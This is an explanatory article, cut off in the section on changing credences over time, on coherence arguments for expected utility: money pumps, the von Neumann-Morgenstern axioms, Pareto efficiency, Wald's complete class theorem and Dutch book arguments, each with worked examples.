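# Coherence arguments for expected utility and the avoidance of dominated choices

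## Preferences, expected utility and the form of a coherence argument

In decision theory, a coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose preferences or beliefs break certain rules will, in some situations, make choices that lead to a worse result than it could have had. The usual conclusion is that a rational agent obeys the rules and therefore maximises expected utility. Roughly, such an agent values an uncertain option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

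*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to the subject, begins with a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The waiter is about to serve a slice of mushroom, and the customer pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter next offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom, both at no charge. The customer accepts both offers and now has the original slice and one penny less.

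Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Frank Ramsey had made a related argument about degrees of belief in the 1920s. Later versions of his argument are called Dutch book arguments. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

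### Preferences and prospects

A preference is a comparison between two options. The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, meaning the agent finds X at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between them.

Whether preferences can have gaps depends on what a preference is. Many economists treat preferences as only dispositions to choose. On that view there are no gaps, because a person faced with two options must end up with one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Gaps are then possible, because a person can pick one of two options without judging either one better or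 both equally good.

The options are often uncertain. A final outcome is a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, and a prospect (or lottery) is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Given a function u that assigns a number, a utility, to each outcome, the expected utility of a prospect X is

EU(X) = Σ u(o) · p(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and p(o) is the probability of o in X. Suppose Alice values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers her a coin toss in exchange for one apple: heads brings an orange, tails brings three plums. With a fair coin the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. The apple is worth 1, so an expected utility maximiser accepts.

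That calculation assumes that Alice's likes and dislikes come as numbers and that multiplying those numbers by probabilities is the right way to combine them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published a theory in 1944 in which both assumptions follow from conditions on preferences alone.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The modern version of the theory has four axioms. Each applies to all prospects X, Y and Z.

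- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. This forbids having no ranking, not even a tie, between a policy that makes two more people literate and one that lets two more people reach the age of sixty.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. This forbids the pizza customer's circle.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the agent prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to a chance p of Y (and otherwise Z). This forbids preferring a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok while preferring a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam.
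- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then the agent prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. This forbids someone who would like ten dollars from refusing every gamble that offers ten dollars at some risk of death, however small the risk.

Many people balk at the last of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, and so accept a tiny chance of being killed by a car for a near-certain ten dollars.

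Fishburn and Wakker point out in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied probabilities to classes of equally good lotteries instead of to single lotteries, and so implicitly assumed that swapping one lottery for an equally good one inside a larger gamble makes no difference. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements in 1950.

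The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all prospects X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The simplest version covers prospects with finitely many possible outcomes.

The proof uses gambles to measure utility. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Given continuity and the other axioms, the traveller finds some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. Independence then implies that this gamble can replace Bangkok in any prospect without making the prospect better or worse. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam thus becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of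 Amsterdam. Every prospect reduces in the same way to a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the expected utility of the original prospect. Because the traveller prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, they rank all prospects by expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been at 4, still three quarters of the way up. In general, multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives a function that represents the same preferences, and no other change does. So only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes reflect the agent's preferences, while the unit and the zero point are a matter of convention, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It therefore makes no sense to ask how much utility someone has had in total.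 We also can't use the numbers to compare people, since two travellers could share every preference in the example even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other thinks it only the least bad option.

Utility in this sense is a numerical summary of preferences that the agent already has. It is not another good for the agent to pursue alongside holidays and fruit, and an agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions without calculating anything.

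Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His agent ranks acts whose outcomes depend on which state of the world is actual. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, it fixes a unique probability function for the states together with a utility function for the outcomes. Preferences can reveal beliefs because, for example, someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

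### What the theorems leave open

Results like these are called representation theorems, and none of them is about losses. For instance, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that no utility function represents the preferences of an agent with a preferential gap, but it doesn't establish whether the agent is worse off as a result.

The name "coherence theorem" can obscure the difference between two kinds of result. Arbital's reference entry *Coherence theorems* defines coherence theorems as results showing that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". It then adds a second class, theorems that translate coherent preferences or beliefs into a mathematical structure, and its list of examples mixes the two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem belongs to the second class, so a separate argument is needed to show that violating its axioms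 carries a penalty.

One could accept the axioms because they look right, without appealing to a penalty for violating them. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* takes this approach, treating representation theorems as the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility because they start from minimal and intuitively plausible constraints. But intuitions differ, and although Independence seems obvious in the abstract, many people violate it in particular cases and stand by their choices on reflection.

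A coherence argument is meant to give such people a reason to change their minds. Fishburn and Wakker recount that Savage, in letters of 1950, persuaded the economist Paul Samuelson that independence was a sensible norm, at first with a "book-making" argument. Samuelson soon found a different argument more convincing, which was that the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another, so they cannot make each other better or worse as goods consumed together can.

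### Three kinds of dominated choice

The penalty in a coherence argument is a dominated result, which is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The respects can be goods, states of the world or whole plans, and writers on coherence use "dominated" for all three.

Dominance across goods needs the fewest assumptions. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would have had 3 more apples and just as many oranges. This outcome is worse for her as long as she prefers more apples to fewer, regardless of how many apples she would trade for an orange.

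The earlier coin toss, which Alice enters by giving up one apple, illustrates dominance across states of the world. If the coin lands heads, she gets an orange, worth 2 to her; if it lands tails, she gets three plums, worth 1.5. Either prize is better than the apple, worth 1, so refusing is dominated, and she doesn't need to know whether the coin is fair. If the tails prize were only one plum, worth 0.5, the expected utility of the toss with a fair coin would be 1.25, so she should still accept according to the theory. But refusing would no longer be dominated, because she would do better keeping her apple if the coin landed tails. In a single choice, then, maximising expected utility is a stricter requirement than avoiding dominated options.

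Reasoning state by state also assumes that the choice does not affect which state comes about. Suppose a smoker divides the possible states into a long life and a short one, and finds smoking more pleasant in each. Quitting then looks dominated, but the argument fails because smoking makes the short life more likely.

In the third kind, the agent compares whole plans for a series of choices. If the pizza customer begins with ten pennies, accepting every offer leaves the customer with a slice of mushroom and nine pennies, while refusing every offer leaves the customer with the same slice and all ten. Gustafsson calls the first result a souring of the second, meaning that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. That respect need not be money, and an agent who does not prefer more money to less does nothing irrational by giving it away. This case differs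 from the others because each swap, taken alone, led to a topping the customer liked better, and only the series as a whole was a mistake.

### The argument step by step

For any one of the axioms, the argument runs as follows.

1. An otherwise rational agent who violates the axiom would, in some possible situation, end up with a dominated result, even while knowing in advance every choice it would face.
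2. Ending up with a dominated result in those circumstances is irrational.
3. If certain preferences would force an agent into irrational conduct in some possible situation, those preferences are themselves irrational, whether or not the situation ever arises.
4. So a rational agent satisfies the axiom.

If the argument succeeds for all four axioms, the representation theorem supplies the rest: one can represent any rational agent as maximising expected utility.

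The requirement of advance knowledge makes the test fair, since a person who loses money to a trader with inside information may have sensible preferences. It also makes the first premise harder to establish, because an agent who can see the whole series of offers may refuse the early ones. The word "would" raises another difficulty, because some preferences permit each losing step without requiring it. It is debatable whether a loss counts against an agent's preferences if the agent could have avoided it without acting against any of them.

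Gustafsson gives arguments of this form for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he gives what he describes as "almost a money-pump argument". His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms. An agent who can escape the argument for completeness can therefore escape the others too, at least as he states them.

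Even if every violator can lose in this way, it takes a further step to conclude that the preferences are at fault. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) names this step and rejects it. Its main example concerns belief. Joachim is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. The first claim entails the second, so his confidence looks irrational on its face. A Dutch book argument tries to establish the irrationality indirectly, from the bets that Joachim's beliefs would lead him to accept. The paper contends that such arguments fail and that the same objections apply to money pumps.

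The argument at least has a gap here. The pizza customer may never meet a waiter who makes those three offers in that order, and preferences that cost a penny in one contrived encounter might do no harm in any other. Gustafsson fills the gap with a principle of "preferential invulnerability", which is in effect the third premise above. The principle has some appeal, since whether preferences are rational should hardly depend on whom one happens to meet. But it is an assumption about rationality that a money-pump argument needs and can't prove.

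The conclusion does not determine which preference the pizza customer should give up. Any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings would stop the customer from paying to end up with the topping they started with.

It is also a conclusion about what rationality requires, not about what agents are actually like. One can agree that circular preferences are irrational and still expect many people to have them. Gustafsson defends only the claim about rationality. The Arbital entry also predicts that if the process that made an AI system very capable has removed every self-defeating habit that humans could notice, the system will probably look to humans as though it had consistent utilities and probabilities. That prediction could be true even without a norm of rationality to support it, but it depends on a factual premise about how such systems are produced, which no money pump or representation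 theorem establishes.

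## Not wasting resources: Pareto efficiency, exchange rates and Wald's theorem

An agent can waste resources without having circular preferences. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts with trades that are dominated across goods, such as Alice's fruit trades, and argues that an agent who avoids them must trade at consistent rates. This argument first covers known amounts, and a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald extends it to uncertain outcomes, where the exchange rates look like probabilities.

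### A hospital with a fixed budget

The main example comes from a psychology experiment from 2000. Robert, a hospital administrator, could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on better equipment and higher salaries. Most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question. But equipment saves lives too, so Robert has to choose between lives whatever he does.

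Suppose he has $100 million, cares only about the number of lives saved, and counts every life equally. Three of his options are:

- hygiene training for nurses, at $10,000 for an expected 100 lives ($100 per life);
- a dialysis machine, at $100,000 for 3 lives (about $33,000 per life);
- Johnny's transplant, at $1,000,000 for 1 life.

If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left over by swapping them. The same goes for less extreme cases. If he funds one programme at $600,000 per life and turns down another at $400,000 per life, moving $1.2 million from the first to the second would lose two lives and save three.

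If Robert can make every programme a little larger or smaller, he avoids such mistakes only when everything he funds costs no more per life saved than anything he turns down. Some price then separates the two groups, and he behaves like someone who will pay up to that price to save a life.

Robert values a dollar only for what it could do elsewhere in the hospital, so this price doesn't measure how much he values money itself. With a larger budget he would fund costlier programmes, and the price would go up. He needn't have any figure in mind, and his choices may not determine a single one. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his behaviour equally well.

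The conclusion can fail when programmes come in fixed sizes. Suppose Robert has $4 million left and two options, one that saves 15 lives for $5 million and one that saves 8 lives for $4 million. He can afford only the smaller programme, so he pays $500,000 per life and forgoes a programme that would have cost about $333,000 per life. He has wasted nothing, even though no single price per life is consistent with both decisions.

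### Alice's exchange rates

Robert might also think that some lives matter more than others. Suppose he would move $100,000 from saving eight seventy-year-olds to saving two ten-year-olds. He is then no longer trying to save as many lives as possible, since this change saves six fewer. His spending could still be Pareto efficient across the two age groups, meaning that he could not save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other. But it is inefficient if he also gives up one child to save two old people elsewhere in the budget. Making that trade twice would lose both of the children he had gained and save only four old people in place of the eight he had given up.

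Alice's fruit trades have the same structure. She started with 8 apples and 1 orange, and three trades left her with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she values fruit at fixed rates, each trade puts a limit on what an orange can be worth to her:

| Trade | Sensible only if an orange is worth |
|---|---|
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | at least 4 apples |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | at most 2 apples |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | at most 3 apples |

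No rate meets all three conditions. If one had, no trade would have lowered the total value of Alice's fruit at that rate, so she could not have ended up with fewer apples and no more oranges. The same reasoning works for any number of goods. Someone who values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1 will give 4 strawberries for a plum, but won't give 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple.

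So consistent rates protect Alice from this kind of loss. The harder claim is the converse, that without consistent rates she must be wasting something. Suppose she stops after the second trade, with 2 apples and 2 oranges. She has bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold one for 2, but she has one more orange than she started with. Whether she has wasted anything depends on what else she could have done. If she could have made half of the first trade, giving 4 apples for 1 orange, she would have had 4 apples and 2 oranges, which is better. If the first trade was all or nothing, her alternatives were 8 apples and 1 orange, 10 apples and no oranges, or no apples and 3 oranges. Each of these has fewer apples or fewer oranges than she ended up with, so in that case she wasted nothing.

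Her choices might even be sensible, because the rate at which someone will trade can depend on what they already have. After the first trade she has no apples, and people often care more about getting a first apple than a ninth.

### The geometry of efficient choices

We can write each available result as a point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that lists the amounts of n goods, and call the set of these points S. A point x* in S is Pareto efficient if no other point in S has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. The set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In Alice's case, this means she can mix any two results in any proportion.

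If S is convex and x* is efficient, then there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and not all zero, such that

w₁x₁* + … + wₙxₙ* ≥ w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ for every y in S.

The point x* maximises a weighted sum of the goods. To prove this, let P be the set of all points that have more of every good than x*. Because x* is efficient, P and S have no points in common. Both sets are convex, and disjoint convex sets always lie on opposite sides of some flat boundary, which is a line when there are two goods and a hyperplane when there are more. The boundary consists of the points whose weighted sum equals some constant c, and we can choose the signs of the weights and c so that the sum is at most c everywhere in S and at least c everywhere in P.

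None of the weights can be negative, because P contains points with arbitrarily large amounts of any single good, and a negative weight on that good would bring the sum below c at some of them. The sum at x* is exactly c, because x* belongs to S and has points of P arbitrarily close to it. So nothing in S has a higher weighted sum than x*. The boundary is a supporting hyperplane because it touches S at x*.

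The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. If w₂ is three times w₁, then gaining one unit of the second good makes up for losing three units of the first.

The proof depends on convexity. Suppose an agent must choose between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and cannot mix them. The option (4, 4) is efficient because each of the other options provides none of one good. But no fixed weights give it the highest score. If the weights add up to 1, the three options score 10w₁, 10w₂ and 4. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or more, so one of the first two options scores at least 5.

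An agent with the curved utility function √x₁ + √x₂ chooses (4, 4), which has a utility of 4, over the other two options, which have about 3.16. This agent has complete and transitive preferences and wastes nothing, but doesn't value the goods at a fixed rate.

If the agent can mix the options, half of (10, 0) and half of (0, 10) make (5, 5), which has more of both goods than (4, 4). The agent with the curved utility function would now choose (5, 5). An agent who weights the two goods equally could also choose it, but would value every other mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10) just as highly. So when the set of options is convex, even an agent who likes balance chooses as a fixed-rate trader might. The rates apply only to that choice, and the same agent could act on different rates if the options were different.

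### Wald's theorem

None of this involves probability. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* calls Wald's complete class theorem "the real argument" for the claim that an agent must multiply utilities by probabilities, but acknowledges having no simple demonstration of the theorem. The theorem applies the geometry above to states of the world instead of goods.

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered problems in which someone makes an observation and then decides what to do. One of his examples is a manufacturer's inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a sample. In a simplified version, suppose that 10% of the items in a good batch and 60% of those in a bad batch are defective, and that the inspector tests one item. The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

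A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. Its risk in a given state is its expected loss in that state, which here is the probability of a wrong decision.

| Rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 1 |
| Always reject | 1 | 0 |
| Accept if the item works | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Accept if the item is defective | 0.9 | 0.6 |

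Accepting if the item works dominates the last rule in the table across states, because it has a lower risk whether the batch is good or bad. Wald calls a rule admissible if no other rule dominates it. An admissible rule need not dominate every inadmissible one, as Rougier (2015) points out in *Statistical Decision Theory*. For example, always accepting is admissible, but it has a higher risk than the last rule when the batch is bad. Someone who learns that their rule is inadmissible therefore knows that a better one exists, but may not know which.

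Suppose that before the observation, the inspector thinks the batch is good with probability g. This probability distribution over the states is called a prior. A Bayes rule for a prior is a rule with the lowest average risk, with each state's risk weighted by its prior probability. Accepting only if the item works has an average risk of 0.4 − 0.3g, always accepting has 1 − g, and always rejecting has g. Accepting only if the item works is therefore a Bayes rule for any g between 4/13 and 6/7 (roughly 31% and 86%).

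Wald's theorem connects admissible rules with Bayes rules. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that under weak conditions the Bayes rules form an "essentially complete" class, meaning that for any rule outside the class, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. A complete class is stricter, because each rule outside it must be dominated by some rule inside it.

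The pairs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) from the last section show how the proof works for two states if we treat them as payoffs, so that the first option pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between the first two options. If we judge the toss by its expected payoff in each state, it is worth (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) in both states. No prior makes (4, 4) the best option, because if state 1 has probability q, the first two options have expected payoffs of 10q and 10(1 − q), and at least one of these is 5 or more.

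Randomising thus provides the convexity that was missing with indivisible goods. On a graph of the payoffs, coin tosses with different biases fill in the triangle between the three options, and the undominated points are those on the edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10). For example, the agent gets (7, 3) by choosing the first option with a probability of 70%. Every point that is better in both states lies above and to the right of (7, 3), outside the triangle. The line x₁ + x₂ = 10 separates those points from the triangle and gives the two states equal weights. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a prior of ½ for each state, and under that prior no option has a higher expected payoff than (7, 3). With more states, a supporting hyperplane takes the place of the line.

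The theorem counts against some natural methods. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) discusses a forecaster who predicts the next toss of a coin from the fraction of heads so far. After three heads in three tosses, the forecaster gives tails a probability of zero. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. If the next toss is tails, the loss is infinite. Any coin that can land either way could produce three heads and then a tail, so the method has infinite risk for every such coin. The forecaster can avoid this by adding half a head and half a tail to the count, which makes the probability of heads 87.5% after three heads. This is a Bayes rule for a particular prior, and its risk is finite for every such coin.

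### Zero probabilities and two kinds of dominance

Informal statements of the theorem often run two kinds of dominance together. One option strictly dominates another if it is better in every state. It weakly dominates the other if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Wald's definition of admissibility uses weak dominance. If there are finitely many states and the agent can randomise freely, then:

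- an option maximises expected payoff for some prior if and only if no option strictly dominates it;
- an option that maximises expected payoff for a prior with no zeros is not even weakly dominated;
- an option that is not weakly dominated maximises expected payoff for some prior, but that prior may have to give some states a probability of zero.

Adding the option (10, −1) to the example shows why zero probabilities matter. (10, 0) weakly dominates it, but an agent who is certain of state 1 expects 10 from either, so (10, −1) still maximises expected payoff for that prior. *On Experiments* (2025) states the theorem as "if and only if", so that a rule is admissible exactly when it is a Bayes rule for some prior. The option (10, −1) shows that the "if" half is false unless the prior gives every state a positive probability.

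The other half of the theorem, that every undominated choice is best for some prior, can be false if priors must give every possibility a positive probability. A reader's comment on *Complete Class*, an online essay about the theorem, gives the example of someone who announces a probability that a coin will land heads and whose loss is the squared error. Announcing 0 is undominated, since it is the only forecast with no loss if the coin lands tails. But the best forecast is the prior probability of heads, so announcing 0 is best only for a prior that gives heads no chance.

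This problem doesn't arise when the agent has finitely many options to randomise between, and Rougier correctly states the theorem for that case with strictly positive priors. The finite case is different because the set of achievable risks has flat sides. If a line touches the set at an undominated point and gives one state no weight, we can make both weights positive by tilting the line slightly, or until it lies along the next side. Rougier instead argues that the slightest reduction in any component of an admissible rule's risk would take it outside the set, but this is also true of the forecast of 0, for which no strictly positive prior exists.

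With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. The version in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) requires a compact set of states (roughly, bounded and including its limits), risks that vary continuously with the state, and a set of achievable risks that is closed from below. More generally, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules and not a Bayes rule itself, according to Polson and Zantedeschi.

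*Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which a player can avoid dominated strategies without maximising expected utility under any prior. The player can refuse to play, or can pick a whole number and win unless it matches a hidden one. Refusing is undominated, because any number the player picks might be the hidden one. But whatever the prior, some numbers have a probability as close to zero as we like, so picking a sufficiently improbable one has a higher expected utility than refusing, however bad it is to lose.

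The game does not allow the player to randomise, though. A player who picked at random from a thousand numbers would have at most a 0.1% chance of losing, whatever the hidden number was. In every state, this has higher expected utility than refusing, unless a loss is at least 999 times as bad as a win is good. For any finite ratio, refusing is dominated if the player can pick from enough numbers. The example therefore depends on what we assume about randomised choices, and Wald makes substantial assumptions about them.

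### What Wald assumes

Wald supposes that, in each state, the agent either prefers one of any two decisions to the other or prefers neither, and he represents these preferences by a numerical loss. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, so this representation rules out preferential gaps within a state. Wald's theorem therefore can't show that such gaps disadvantage the agent.

Wald recognised that the numbers could be hard to find, especially when deciding whether to accept a scientific hypothesis. When errors are of "completely different kinds", such as some that cause deaths and others that cost money, he suggested that one might want to limit the probability of one kind and choose among the rules that stay within that limit.

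He also assumes that expected loss is the right way to evaluate a rule in a given state, saying only that it "seems reasonable" to judge a rule entirely by its risk. The case against (4, 4) depends on this assumption. Suppose the payoffs are in thousands of dollars and the agent's utility is the square root of the payoff. Then (4, 4) gives a utility of 2 in each state. The coin toss pays either 10 or nothing in each state, for an expected utility of about 1.58, so this agent makes no mistake in preferring (4, 4).

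If the payoffs are already utilities, choosing (4, 4) is a mistake. But this assumes a scale on which an even chance of 10 or 0 is better than 4 for certain, and von Neumann and Morgenstern needed their axioms, including independence, to construct such a scale. Using Wald's theorem to justify those axioms would therefore be circular. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) develops an alternative that compares whole distributions of results instead of averages. By that standard, the coin toss does not dominate (4, 4), because it has a higher chance of paying nothing.

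Finally, Wald assumes that the probability of each observation in each state is given, such as the 10% chance that an item from a good batch is defective. *Complete Class* proposes to do without this assumption by counting measurement errors as part of the state, so that a good batch with a defective sample is one state and a good batch with a working sample is another. The essay also tries to weaken the other assumptions. It first applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each state to obtain utilities, and then also treats coin tosses as part of the state, so that violating independence becomes a dominated choice. This last step is only a sketch, and the agent still needs a complete ranking in each state.

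*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* objects that Wald's theorem starts by assuming a utility function. This is true of the standard version, and it is one reason people disagree about whether to call the result a "coherence theorem". The theorem shows that if an agent already has utilities for the results in each state and already uses expected utility for gambles with known chances, then avoiding dominated rules commits it to acting as if the states had probabilities too. This is still a substantial result, because many people who are happy to assign a probability to a coin toss would refuse to assign one to, say, a scientific hypothesis.

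The theorem also has an advantage over money pumps. *Complete Class* notes that money pumps and Dutch books show that someone is irrational by exploiting them in a hypothetical game, whereas the theorem lets us help them by pointing out a better option. The inspector who uses a dominated rule has a higher risk in the problem they actually face.

### Whether the weights are beliefs

The prior that Wald's theorem provides need not be what the agent believes. An inspector who goes by the test acts like someone who thinks the probability that the batch is good is anywhere from 31% to 86%, so we can't work out from the rule alone which probability the inspector holds.

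A cautious inspector might instead choose, without using a prior, the rule with the lowest maximum risk, which statisticians call the minimax rule. In the example, this means rejecting the batch without a test with probability 3/13 and going by the test otherwise, for a risk of about 0.31 in either state. This is a Bayes rule for a prior of 4/13 that the batch is good. But if the inspector is 90% confident that the batch is good, always accepting has an average risk of only 0.1, so the minimax rule does not minimise expected loss by the inspector's own credences. The rule is still undominated, so an agent can avoid dominated rules without maximising expected utility by its own credences.

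Wald did not think of the priors as beliefs. He wrote that in many statistical problems the existence of a prior "cannot be postulated", and that he discussed Bayes rules mainly because of their role in his results about complete classes. He thought the minimax rule generally reasonable when no prior was available. Statisticians still agree on discarding inadmissible rules, but according to *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* they have no consensus on how to choose among the rest.

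When the coordinates stand for people, the same geometry yields weights that aren't beliefs. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem concerns a group whose members each maximise expected utility. If the group's preferences also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group prefers one prospect to another whenever every member does, then it maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *Complete Class* derives a very similar result by treating each person as Wald treats a state, with the person's weight replacing the state's probability. Neither result requires the weights to be equal. A reader of the essay objects that the weights may only describe a decision after the fact. For example, John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, always selects an efficient outcome, so some set of weights fits it. But those weights depend on which outcomes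 were available, and the parties didn't use them to reach the agreement.

The case for treating the weights as beliefs is stronger when an agent makes several decisions that depend on the same states. Polson and Zantedeschi note that each rule in a series can be admissible even if each is a Bayes rule for a different prior, so that no single prior fits the series. Suppose an agent accepts an offer worth (1, −2), which makes sense if state 1 has a probability of at least 2/3. The agent also accepts an offer worth (−2, 1), which makes sense if that probability is at most 1/3. Neither choice is dominated on its own, but together they are worth (−1, −1), so the agent would have done better in both states by refusing both.

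## Dutch books: sure losses and degrees of belief

Dutch book arguments start from credences, the degrees of belief an agent actually has, expressed as numbers, whereas the weights in Wald's theorem need not be anyone's beliefs. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently argued that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability would accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Ramsey made the point in passing in a 1926 paper. In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti identified credences with the rates at which a person would bet. Philosophers use the term probabilism for the conclusion that rational credences obey the laws of probability.

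### From credences to prices

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. The argument assumes that an agent with credence p in the claim values the ticket at p dollars and is willing to buy or sell it at that price.

Suppose someone is 60% confident that a coin will land heads and 70% confident that it will land tails. A bookmaker sells them a ticket on heads for 60 cents and a ticket on tails for 70 cents. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so they have spent $1.30 to get $1. If their credences had added up to only 90%, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from them for 90 cents and collected $1.

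*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also gives a version without money. The same person can trade one apple for 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. By their credences, the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

The laws of probability amount to three rules, and a price that breaks any of them leads to a sure loss.

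- No credence is below 0. Someone who values a ticket at minus 10 cents will pay 10 cents to get rid of it, although keeping it could never cost them anything.
- A logical truth has a credence of 1. Someone who values a ticket on one at 90 cents will sell for 90 cents something that is certain to pay $1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. Suppose someone values the separate tickets at 30 and 40 cents, but a ticket on "one or the other" at 80 cents. They will buy the combined ticket and sell the other two, for a net cost of 10 cents, and the payouts will cancel whatever happens.

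This is the Dutch book theorem. By itself it gives no reason to obey the rules, because people who obey them might be just as exposed to sure losses. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek compares this to the observation that everyone who breaks the rules will eventually die, which is also true of everyone who obeys them. The argument therefore needs a converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved separately in 1955: if an agent's prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. By the agent's own probabilities, each bet has an expected payoff of zero, and so does any finite set of them, whereas a set that lost money in every state would have a negative expected payoff.

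The converse theorem excludes only bets that lose in every state. An agent who is certain of something that could be false will pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. The agent can lose but cannot gain, so refusing the ticket weakly dominates buying it. Abner Shimony concluded in 1955 that rational agents reserve certainty for what their evidence entails. As Hájek notes, this restriction is hard to combine with the usual rule for learning, which makes an agent certain of whatever it learns.

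### Conditional bets

The probability of R given Q, written P(R|Q), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of Q. To derive this formula from betting, we need a conditional ticket, one that pays $1 if Q and R are both true, pays nothing if Q is true and R is false, and is refunded if Q is false. Suppose an agent sets these prices:

- $0.60 for a ticket on Q;
- $0.70 for a conditional ticket on R given Q;
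- $0.20 for a ticket on Q and R together.

Given the first two prices, the third should be 0.6 × 0.7 = $0.42. A bookmaker exploits the difference by selling the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buying ten of the third.

| | Q false | Q true, R false | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tickets on Q | +6 | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Ten conditional tickets | 0 | +7 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
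| Ten tickets on both | −2 | −2 | 10 − 2 = +8 |
| Bookmaker's profit | +4 | +1 | +1 |

The profit varies between cases only because the bookmaker sold more tickets on Q than necessary. Selling seven instead of ten would make the profit $2.20 in every case, ten times the 22 cents by which the third price is too low.

### Changing credences over time

The bets so far all take place at one time, so they constrain only an agent's credences at that time. The standard rule for changing credences, conditionalization, requires an agent that learns only E to set its new credence in any claim A to its old credence in A given E. David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for this rule, and Paul Teller first reported the argument in 1973.

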